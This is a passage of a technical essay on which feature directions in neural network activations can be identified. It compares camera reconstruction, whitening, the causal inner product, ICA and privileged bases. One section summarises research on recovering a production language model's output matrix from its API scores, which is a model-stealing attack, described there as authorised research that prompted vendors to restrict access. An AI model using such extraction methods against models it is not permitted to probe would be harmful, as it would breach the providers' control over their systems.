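| What two solutions must agree on | The image positions of matched points | The probability of every output for every input |
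| Rank condition | Eight independent equations for F | d independent differences between output vectors |
| A common failure | All the points lie on a flat wall | There are fewer than d + 1 classes |
| Remaining freedom | A projective transformation | An invertible d×d matrix |

More data of the same kind does not fix either failure. Photographing more points on the wall leaves the cameras ambiguous, and adding more pictures from the same ten classes leaves the extra dimensions of the activation unconstrained.

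The theorem for networks is harder to apply to real data than the one for reconstruction. Small errors in the image positions cause small errors in the reconstruction unless the scene is close to a critical configuration. In a network, though, a small error in the probabilities can come with a large error in the log ratios, even when the output vectors are well spread out. The network theorem also covers only the last activation, although Nelson, Fumero and colleagues have since proved a result for intermediate layers.

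Neither theorem identifies individual directions. An invertible matrix can send any nonzero direction in activation space to any other. In the example with cat, dog and fox, the direction (0, 1) in the first network corresponds to (−1, 1) in the second, which mixes both coordinates. If we already knew that (0, 1) represented some property, we could use the matrix to find that property's direction in the second network. But the equal predictions give no reason to choose (0, 1) over any other direction.

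## What narrows an unknown linear map to a rotation?

A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, whereas a rotation leaves every length unchanged. If we see a set of vectors only after the map has been applied, but know that they all had length 1 before, we can work out how the map stretches space and undo the stretching. Only a rotation or reflection then remains unknown. The vectors of known length can be the camera axes in a reconstruction, or the activations that leave the last normalisation layer in a language model.

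### Cameras with perpendicular axes

The front and back of a distant building appear at almost the same scale, so we can treat the camera as orthographic. Apart from a shift, the image coordinates of a scene point X are then i · X and j · X, where i and j are unit vectors along the horizontal and vertical axes of the photograph. The coordinates are not divided by depth, so the ambiguity is affine from the start.

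Tomasi and Kanade (1992), in *Shape and Motion from Image Streams under Orthography*, tracked P points through F frames and put their image coordinates in a 2F × P table Y. Subtracting each row's average removes the shifts and leaves Y = CX, where the rows of C are the axes i and j for every frame, and the columns of X are now the positions of the points relative to their centroid. C has three columns, so without noise the rank of Y is at most 3.

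Standard software can split Y into two factors of the right sizes, Ĉ and X̂, but the true factors are C = ĈA and X = A⁻¹X̂ for some unknown A in GL(3). To find A, we use what we know about the axes. If î is the row of Ĉ that corresponds to i, then i = îA, and the squared length of i is îAAᵀîᵀ. Writing Q for AAᵀ, we get three equations from each frame:

îQîᵀ = 1, ĵQĵᵀ = 1, îQĵᵀ = 0.

These equations are linear in Q, which is symmetric and has six distinct entries. Two frames supply six equations, but one of them is redundant, so we need at least three frames.

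A Cholesky factorisation then gives a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Q. As with the slanted cube, L can differ from the true A only by a rotation or reflection, so the ambiguity shrinks from GL(3) to O(3). Tomasi and Kanade mention only the rotation, which they remove by aligning the coordinates with the first frame. A reflection also remains, because reversing the sign of every axis and every point leaves Y unchanged.

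They tested the method on 150 frames of a small plastic model of a building. They tracked 388 points, so Y had 116,400 entries, while C and X together had only 2,064. The recovered camera rotation was within 0.4 degrees of the true one in every frame, and distances on the recovered model agreed with ruler measurements to about a millimetre.

Factorisation alone would not have achieved this. In *A Factorization Based Algorithm for multi-Image Projective Structure and Motion*, Sturm and Triggs (1996) factorised a similar table for perspective cameras. That table has rank 4 after a correction for depth. Their cameras were uncalibrated, so they had no equations like the three above and recovered the scene only up to a projective transformation.

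### Activations on a sphere

A language model's scores are z = Wf, where f is the last activation and the rows of W are the tokens' output vectors. This equation alone determines W and f only up to an invertible linear map. But in most recent models, RMSNorm comes just before W. If we merge its gains into W, every f has the same length, which we can take to be 1. The activations therefore lie on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid. The shape of the ellipsoid shows how much W stretches each direction.

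As an example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three tokens, the third of which always has a score of 0. For three inputs, the scores (u, v) of the other two tokens are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0.8). Because the activations lie on a circle, the scores lie on an ellipse, au² + 2buv + cv² = 1. The three inputs give

4a = 1, a + 2b + c = 1, 4a + 3.2b + 0.64c = 1,

and the solution is a = 0.25, b = −0.25 and c = 1.25. The matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) factorises as MᵀM, where M has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). Multiplying the scores by M gives vectors of length 1.

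| Input | Scores | Recovered activation | True activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The scores for the first two inputs are 45 degrees apart, but the recovered activations are 90 degrees apart, as the true activations are. All three recovered activations differ from the true ones by the same rotation of about 53 degrees. This is Tomasi and Kanade's calculation with activations in place of camera axes.

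### How far the scores determine a real model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues proved in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a model's scores determine W up to an invertible d×d matrix, provided that W and the activations have full rank. They confirmed this on six open models and, with OpenAI's permission, on two of its closed models. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the access that made this possible. They also proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores, because a transformer can absorb a rotation of its residual stream. Taking the sphere into account reduces the ambiguity to the orthogonal group O(d).

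No further analysis of the scores can remove this rotation, because rotating every activation and every output vector by the same rotation leaves every score unchanged (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*). In a toy model with 64 dimensions, Khilar recovered W up to a rotation with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's precision.

The sphere also strengthens the theorem of Roeder and colleagues that f = Af′ when two models make exactly the same predictions. If both models end in RMSNorm, f and f′ both have length 1, so f′ᵀ(AᵀA − I)f′ = 0 for every input. If the activations vary enough, this holds only when AᵀA = I, so A is a rotation or reflection.

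Outputs from real models fit the ellipsoid well. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) compared outputs from several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, with each model's ellipsoid. The outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the previous saved version of the same model. They lie slightly inside the ellipsoid because normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

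In practice, however, someone who sees only a large model's outputs can't find its ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in d dimensions that may be off-centre has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, or 8,394,752 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. The time to fit them grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling the dimensions makes the fit take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that fitting the ellipsoid of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on the computer they used. Noise can also produce a fitted matrix that isn't positive definite, and such a matrix doesn't describe an ellipsoid and has no Cholesky factor. This happened with some of their small models until they switched to a method that allows only ellipsoids.

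### Below the last layer

Much less is determined about the layers below. Khilar considered a toy network with one MLP before the final normalisation, whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The MLP's first weight matrix had 2,048 degrees of freedom, but 1,792 of them affected only the other 56 dimensions, so changing them made no difference to any output. Even the number of neurons was ambiguous, because two added neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel.

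This example exaggerates the problem if a real model's inputs vary in more directions, but it still shows why the sphere helps so much at the last layer and not elsewhere. The scores are a linear function of the last activation, whereas earlier weights affect the scores through nonlinear functions and only for the inputs the model receives.

### Whitening the activations

A researcher who can read activations directly can also reduce an unknown linear map to a rotation by whitening, which means multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction, so their covariance is the identity matrix. Suppose a linear map relates two sets of activations, and we whiten both. The map R between the whitened sets takes one identity covariance to another, so RRᵀ = I and R is a rotation or reflection.

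*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that whitening narrows the unknown linear map to a rotation in canonical correlation analysis, because it removes all stretching and shearing but no rotation. Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, is only one possible whitening matrix. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) describes it as the canonical choice, but following it with any rotation whitens the activations equally well.

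The mathematics of whitening resembles that for the camera axes and the sphere, but the justification is different. That the axes are perpendicular and equal in length is an assumption about the camera, which we can test against the data. If the camera had zoomed in during filming, for example, the axes would in effect have changed length, and with enough frames no Q would satisfy all the equations. Whitening can't fail in this way, because we can whiten activations from any network as long as they span the space. Cain therefore calls it a gauge choice, a convention that fixes which lengths and angles we use.

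Whitening also depends on the choice of inputs, so an angle measured after whitening depends on both the model and the sample of text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose we whiten using only the first two inputs (without subtracting their average, to keep the numbers simple). The two activations are then 90 degrees apart. If we include the third input, they are about 109 degrees apart, although neither the model nor the two activations have changed. This does little harm when comparing two models on the same inputs, since both are whitened using those inputs.

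### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch looked for a better-justified choice. They wanted to relate two kinds of direction that researchers often treat as interchangeable. A probe w measures a property of an activation f as the dot product w · f, while a steering vector v is added to the activation to change the property. A change of coordinates affects them differently. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same measurements. The two vectors were identical before the change and are now 37 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors gives consistent results under every invertible map. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a formula that defines lengths and angles.

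*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training does not determine an inner product, because the training loss depends only on the predictions. It therefore proposes using a causal inner product, which makes any two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, changing from English to French and from male to female are independent, because we can change "king" to "roi", to "queen", or, with both changes, to "reine". Changing from English to French and from English to Russian are not independent, because we can't make both changes to the same word.

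To calculate one, they assume that if we pick a token at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for an independent one. Under this assumption, one candidate for the inner product of two differences u and v between output vectors is

uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then using the ordinary dot product.

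The principle does not determine a unique answer. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and making d concepts perpendicular imposes only d(d − 1)/2 constraints, which leaves d numbers free. These numbers determine the relative lengths of the concept directions. In two dimensions, the sum of two perpendicular concepts is 45 degrees from the first if they have equal length, but 72 degrees if the second is three times as long. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers and use the simplest option.

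They tested the new inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. When they added the male-to-female direction to activations, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. This second result is less independent evidence than it appears, because adding a vector at the last layer changes the log odds of two tokens by exactly its dot product with the difference between their output vectors. If the two concepts are perpendicular under the new inner product, the second result follows automatically.

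### Objections to the causal inner product

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that being nearly perpendicular means little in a space with so many dimensions. They were mainly criticising later work by Park's group on hierarchies of concepts, but the point applies here too. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so most pairs of concepts would look nearly perpendicular even if the model had not arranged them. Whitening can also make directions perpendicular that were not before.

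Golechha and colleagues' criticism of the definition itself is weaker, because it relies on an inner product that cannot exist. They claim that the definition would permit an inner product equal to zero for every two different vectors, but the inner product of a nonzero vector a with 2a is twice that of a with itself, which is positive.

A more recent test supports their main point. The theory for hierarchies predicts that the difference between a concept and its parent is perpendicular to the parent, so the step from "animal" to "dog" should be perpendicular to "animal". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) checked 120 pairs of mathematical concepts in two language models, using a later method from Park's group that whitens the activations. The cosine between the difference and the parent should have been 0, but it was between −0.67 and −0.68.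 When an unrelated concept replaced the parent, it was −0.70. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71, so the method barely distinguished a parent from an unrelated concept.

Other results suggest that the choice of inner product does matter. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models were largely separable under the causal inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on output vectors and obtained meaningful features only after whitening the vectors. But whitening may just have made training easier, so this doesn't show that the whitened angles are the right ones.

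The final normalisation layer provides a competing inner product. Park and colleagues are right that the predictions alone don't determine one, but LLaMA-2 uses RMSNorm, which rescales the final activations to equal length. Once the layer's gains are merged into the unembedding matrix, the architecture gives the ordinary dot product of activations a special role. This dot product generally disagrees with the causal inner product, and its lengths and angles may have nothing to do with meaning. The causal inner product is designed to reflect meaning, but it relies on an assumption about the vocabulary that may be only roughly true.

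### A rotated scene and a rotated network

A leftover rotation does no harm to a reconstructed scene. The plastic building has the same walls, roof and proportions whichever way it faces, and anyone can turn it upright. A rotation also preserves the angles and distances between activations, so we can still tell which inputs a network represents similarly.

But interpretability researchers usually want to know what the individual directions represent. Suppose the true coordinates in the two-dimensional example measure how French and how formal a text is. The third input, with true coordinates (−0.28, 0.96), is then very formal and slightly less French than average. Someone who read the recovered coordinates (0.6, 0.8) as measures of Frenchness and formality would conclude that it was both French and formal. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can spread a single feature evenly over all the coordinates,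 with 1/64 of its strength in each, without changing the angle between any two activations.

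## What narrows a rotation to individual directions?

Suppose that how French and how formal a text is vary independently, and that both are uniformly distributed over the same range (every value is equally common). If we plot many texts with these two properties as coordinates, the points fill a square. After an unknown rotation, we can still see the square's sides and line them up with the axes again. If both properties had the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution instead, the points would form a round cloud, which looks the same however far we turn it.

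Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to recover individual directions. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, usually with no more sources than dimensions, and looks for coordinates that are independent of each other.

### Squares and circles

One way to measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian is its excess kurtosis. To calculate it, we rescale the variable to mean 0 and variance 1, average its fourth power and subtract 3. The result is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If two independent sources with variance 1 have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, a coordinate at an angle θ to the first source has

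κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

| Angle from the true axes | Two uniform sources | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | 0 |

Mixing the uniform sources brings them closer to a Gaussian, and a 45-degree rotation changes the excess kurtosis from −1.2 to −0.6. We can therefore find the true axes by rotating the coordinates until they are as far from Gaussian as possible. Rotating by 90 degrees gives −1.2 again, because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign.

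FastICA, the most widely used program, first whitens the data, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, using a measure less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis is.

Whitening alone is not enough because uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent. Rotating the uniform example by 45 degrees leaves its two coordinates uncorrelated, but the square now stands on a corner, so the range of the second coordinate depends on the first. When the first coordinate is at its maximum of 2.45, the second must be 0, and when the first is 0, the second can be anything from −2.45 to 2.45.

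Unlike whitening, the search for independent coordinates can fail, so ICA's assumption is at least partly testable. If the coordinates still depend on each other at the best angle, the activations were not a linear mixture of independent sources.

### Why independence determines the directions

Comon proved in 1994 that ICA recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the proof to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian.

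Suppose we have whitened the data and found a rotation R that makes the coordinates independent. If a source contributed to two of these coordinates, it would have to be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore contributes to only one coordinate, and its column of R has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. If at most one source is Gaussian, at most one column remains. It must be perpendicular to all the others, so it too has only one nonzero entry, and R is a signed permutation. If two or more sources are Gaussian, we can still recover the non-Gaussian ones, but the Gaussian ones can be rotated among themselves.

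We also cannot separate two sources that enter the data along the same direction, because, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes, we can always merge them into one. For example, if a network added its measures of politeness and formality along a single direction, no analysis of the activations would reveal that there were two measures.

### ICA on language models

Standard ICA software often fails to converge on language model activations. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied it to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, and it converged in only 2 of the 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by dividing each activation by its length and accepting a layer when 95 percent of its components had converged. Their method also uses fewer components in layers where convergence is difficult.

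In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the resulting directions were much less Gaussian than random ones, as expected, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. Two other results are more informative. Annotators could interpret many of the components, which responded to things like word forms, phrase templates and repetition, and a few components were often enough to predict a property of the text. These results show that ICA finds useful, interpretable directions in real models, but not that they are the only directions that fit.

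### Curved mixtures

The theorem depends on the mixture being linear. If the mixture can be any smooth invertible function, independence says almost nothing about the sources.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes Darmois's recipe for producing independent components from almost any data. With two measurements x₁ and x₂, the first component is the percentile of x₁ among all the data. The second is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. This second percentile is uniform whatever x₁ is, so the two components are independent. But if x₁ is the sum of Frenchness and formality, the first component measures only that sum. The recipe produces independent components even when the true sources were not independent.

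Knowing the exact distribution of the sources wouldn't help either. Given two independent uniform sources, we can convert each one to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by any angle, and convert each coordinate back to a uniform variable. The new pair has the same distribution as the original, and a different mixing function maps it to the same data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has many such solutions. Locatello and colleagues used a similar construction in 2019 to prove that no method can separate the factors behind a dataset without assumptions about the data or the model.

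In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort the usual assumptions into four groups. The first group uses an auxiliary variable, such as a label or the time of an observation. Suppose two Gaussian features both have variance 1 in news articles, but the first feature has variance 4 in chat messages. The news articles form a round cloud, and the chat messages form an ellipse whose long axis points along the first feature. Knowing which texts are news and which are chat is enough to find both directions. Similar methods work for curved mixtures if the distribution changes in enough ways.

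Another group uses interventions, or paired observations in which only some factors have changed. A third assumes that each factor directly affects only a few other things. The last restricts the mixing function, for example by assuming that an image is a sum of parts, each of which depends on its own factors.

These assumptions do not always have to hold for every source. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves that sources with a suitably sparse influence on the data can be recovered even if other sources do not meet this condition. Earlier results of this type gave no guarantee if even one source violated the assumption.

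### Layers that preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues restrict the function differently, by assuming that the later layers of a network change distances only slightly. If g is the function these layers compute, then g stretches or shrinks the distance between two nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L, for some small number L.

Suppose two trained networks always give the same output. If we take an activation in the first network, compute its output, and work backwards through the second network, we arrive at the second network's activation for the same input. This round trip changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves distances exactly is a rigid motion, and a map that nearly preserves them is close to one. Nelson and colleagues prove that the two sets of activations match, up to a rigid motion, to within

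c√(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any two activations and c depends on the number of dimensions. The proof also requires that different activations always give different outputs, and that the activations fill a region without holes or dents.

In practice, this guarantee is extremely weak. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, and it does not get smaller in higher dimensions. For the bound to be less than Δ, L must be below about 0.0014, so the later layers can change distances by at most about 0.14 percent. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet that condition. Nelson and colleagues say the assumption is hard to test, and point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

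There is also a gap in how they apply the theorem to language models. Their proof requires two models' last activations to be exactly equal, but the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which they rely on, guarantees equality only up to a linear map. Even if the later layers change nothing, so that L is 0, the activations can still differ by a matrix that is not a rotation. Counting the output matrix as one of the later layers repairs the argument, but then that matrix must nearly preserve distances too. If it did, the scores of a model that ends in RMSNorm would lie close to a sphere instead of an ellipsoid.

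A second theorem shows that if two networks' activations match approximately up to a linear map, then whitening them and applying ICA makes them match approximately up to a signed permutation. The measure that ICA maximises must have a clear peak that is unique apart from relabelling and sign changes, but the features don't have to be independent. The theorem therefore shows that the two networks' directions approximately agree, but not that they are the correct ones.

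Nelson and colleagues add assumptions under which ICA approximately recovers the true factors. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct its input perfectly. Their example of such a process generates pictures of a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it starts. Enlarging it changes more pixels when it is already large, so the process nearly preserves distances only if the square's size stays within limits.

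### Testing the theory on trained networks

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, to reduce each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. They varied how much the decoder distorted distances by making its layers more or less linear. The less it distorted them, the more closely the two autoencoders' representations agreed up to a rigid motion, as the theorem predicts. But the autoencoders with less distortion also rebuilt the digits less accurately, so closer agreement did not mean a better representation.

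They then compared pairs of existing models. For each pair, they found the signed permutation, rigid motion and linear map that best aligned the two sets of activations, and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of Δ. They also ran ICA on each model separately and matched the resulting components.

| Pair of models | Signed permutation | ICA | Rigid motion | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
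| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

If ICA had removed the whole rotation, its error would have been about as low as the best rigid motion's. It closed 59 percent of the gap to that error for the first pair of masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of images. For the two language models it closed only 25 percent, so most of the rotation between them remained.

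Only the masked autoencoders test the new theorem, because the other activations come from the last layer before the output, where the earlier linear result applies. A linear map between the autoencoders' representations fitted much better than a rigid motion, which suggests one is a stretched version of the other. Part of that advantage may come from overfitting, since a linear map has more parameters and all the errors were measured on the data used for fitting.

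Nelson and colleagues tested for correctness on four image datasets with known factors, such as an object's colour, size and position. The scores below measure modularity, which is 1 if each learned coordinate reflects only one factor. β-VAE and QLAE are autoencoders designed to separate factors.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
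| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

ICA helped a lot on the three sets of computer-generated images but hardly at all on MPI3D, which has photographs of a real robot arm. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but QLAE, which they list only in an appendix, scored higher on all four datasets. They also used the true factors to choose the best version of each autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks like these vary every factor independently, which is what ICA assumes.

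The last test used microscope images of cells. Biologists often want to know whether switching off a gene has changed a cell's appearance, but images from different plates also differ for technical reasons, such as how the cells were stained. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder, to tell altered cells from normal ones, and tested them on plates left out of training. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Averaged over six genes, the score was 0.690 for the original activations, 0.717 after whitening, and 0.733 after whitening and ICA. When a random rotation replaced ICA, the score was 0.703, lower than with whitening alone.

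All these rotations contain the same information, but the classifiers were decision trees, which test one coordinate at a time. The comparison with a random rotation is therefore good evidence that ICA's coordinates are more convenient than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show that they correspond to separate biological causes.

### Features that look Gaussian

ICA can't separate Gaussian features, and some networks, such as LeJEPA, are trained to make their activations Gaussian. LeJEPA learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one. If the true factors are Gaussian and change over time in a particular way, LeJEPA recovers them up to a rotation. Studying the activations' distribution further can't remove that rotation.

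*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at how the activations relate to the observations. It defines a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables the factor affects. Suppose that moving an object affects only the first of two pixels, while changing the lighting affects both. The two footprints then contain three pixels in total. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, each new coordinate involves both movement and lighting, so each affects both pixels and the total rises to four. DSReg chooses the rotation with the smallest total.

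The method works only if every factor has a different footprint, a condition that Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. The footprints can overlap, and one can contain another, as in the example. But if two factors affect exactly the same pixels, counting links cannot separate them.

A second condition rules out cancellations between the factors' effects on a pixel. Suppose the pixels are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, where z₁ is position and z₂ is lighting. Rotating the factors to u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2 gives x₁ = √2 u₁ and x₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. There are still three links, so counting them can't distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. This cancellation can't happen if x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂, because the effect of lighting on the first pixel varies with z₂ while the effect of position stays constant, so no fixed rotation can make them cancel.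 Zheng and colleagues prove that under these two conditions, the rotation with the fewest links recovers every factor up to a signed permutation.

In practice, DSReg estimates the links from small differences between neighbouring observations, and minimises the total size of the effects because this is easier than minimising their number. Zheng and colleagues scored DSReg by pairing each recovered coordinate with a true factor and averaging the correlations. On Gaussian factors mixed by a random rotation, it scored 0.90, while FastICA scored 0.64, no better than leaving the factors mixed. On images from the 3DShapes program, with the factors redrawn to be Gaussian, DSReg raised the score from 0.640 to 0.921. When two factors had identical footprints, DSReg found the plane containing them but not the factors themselves, as the theory predicts.

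All the tests so far have used simulated or rendered scenes. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Structural diversity may also be less common in text. Whether a text is in French affects nearly every word, and whether it is formal may too, in which case the two features would affect almost the same words.

### What ICA finds when features are correlated

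Real features are often correlated. Legal texts tend to be formal, and French texts mention Paris more often than English ones. Since ICA starts by whitening, its components are always uncorrelated, so it can't return two correlated features exactly. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 and are treated equally, the closest uncorrelated components each have a correlation of 0.966 with the feature they match. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.85.

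ICA does not necessarily find the closest pair. Suppose a network writes a text's formality F along the direction v and its legal content G along the direction w, so that the activation is Fv + Gw. Suppose also that G = F + E, where E is the legal content beyond what we would expect from the formality, and that F and E are independent and not Gaussian. The activation is then

F(v + w) + Ew,

and ICA returns F and E, with directions v + w and w. It measures formality perfectly but gives it the wrong direction. Someone who added v + w to an activation to make a text more formal would also make it more legal. Nor does any component measure legal content itself.

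With enough data, every run of ICA would give this same answer. It is not the description the network used when it wrote to v and w, and we can't identify that description from the activations alone. One could still defend ICA's answer as a correct description in terms of independent causes, much as current and temperature are enough to describe a circuit.

Some theorems do not need full independence. In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) prove that sources can be identified in several models where they are dependent, such as when their variances rise and fall together. This might describe features that all vary more in emotional writing. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that it can be enough that each source's average does not depend on the value of any other source. This is not always enough, because two Gaussians multiplied by the same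 random number satisfy the condition but still form a round cloud. The condition also implies that the sources are uncorrelated, so it does not cover correlated features such as formality and legal content.

Repeating the analysis doesn't test whether its answer is true. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) ran ICA from eight different starting points on the outputs of several text-embedding models and, on average, found very similar components each time. This shows that the search is reliable on a fixed set of activations, but it would be just as reliable in the example of formality and legal content.

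Comparing the components with known factors is a better test, but correlated factors can distort it. Suppose an encoder mixes two factors a and b into 2a + b and a + 2b. If the factors are independent with equal variance, each mixture has a correlation of 0.89 with its closest factor. If the factors themselves have a correlation of 0.9, that figure rises to 0.99, although the encoder mixes them just as much. Joshi and colleagues found that the average correlation can reach 0.97 for encoders that have not separated the factors at all. When Zheng and colleagues trained on correlated factors, they avoided the problem by scoring DSReg on separate images in which the factors varied independently. This kind of scoring is not possible for most features of a language model, because nobody knows their true values.

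## Do a network's own neurons supply the right directions?

ReLU and similar activation functions act on each neuron of an MLP separately, so rotating the coordinates changes what the layer computes. Coordinates with this property are called a privileged basis. If each neuron also represented a single property of the input, we could take the neuron directions as the feature directions, without assuming that the features are independent.

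A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that a network's neurons supply the right directions. Suppose a picture contains an amount a of cat and an amount b of car, both nonnegative. One network has two neurons that output a and b. A second network has neurons that output a + b and b, and its next layer recovers a by subtraction. Both networks produce the same outputs, and ReLU singles out the neuron axes in both, but one of the second network's neurons responds to both cats and cars.

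That arrangement works because ReLU never has to change its input. If the network needed ReLU(a − 1), which ignores small amounts of cat, a neuron computing ReLU(a + b − 1) would output 0.3 instead of 0 for a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. This is one reason training might give a feature its own neuron. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) mentions nonlinearities of this kind as the usual informal explanation for why any neurons are interpretable.

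### Comparing neurons with other directions

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether neurons were special. They found the pictures that most strongly activated a given neuron in image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits, then did the same for random directions in activation space. Judging by eye, they thought the pictures for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron.

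Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a count in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used pictures with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each of the 256 units in a late layer of an image classifier, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap between these regions and a concept's labelled regions was more than 4 percent of their combined area. Randomly rotating the activations reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by about 80 percent, although a linear classifier would have worked equally well before and after.

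The two results are compatible. Similar pictures tend to have similar activations, so the top few pictures along almost any direction will resemble each other. Matching one concept across a whole dataset is harder, even with a threshold as lenient as 4 percent.

Neurons can be better than random directions without being the best available. Klindt and colleagues studied a 256-neuron early layer of an image classifier. They sorted its activations into 256 clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored every direction by how similar its top five pictures were, using a similarity measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons, even when they used only the more interpretable half of the neurons. The comparison may favour clusters, though, because a cluster's centre lies among similar pictures.

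### Preferred axes in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. We might have expected a large feature to lie in an arbitrary direction, spread over many coordinates, because the residual stream has no ReLU of its own and its normalisation layers depend only slightly on the choice of axes.

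Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had absolute values above 6. They also measured kurtosis, this time across the coordinates of a single activation rather than across many texts. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and their excess kurtosis is about 0. If a single feature occupied one coordinate and the rest were zero, the excess kurtosis would be about 1,275. The trained model's activations were far from Gaussian, but after a random rotation their excess kurtosis was almost exactly 0.

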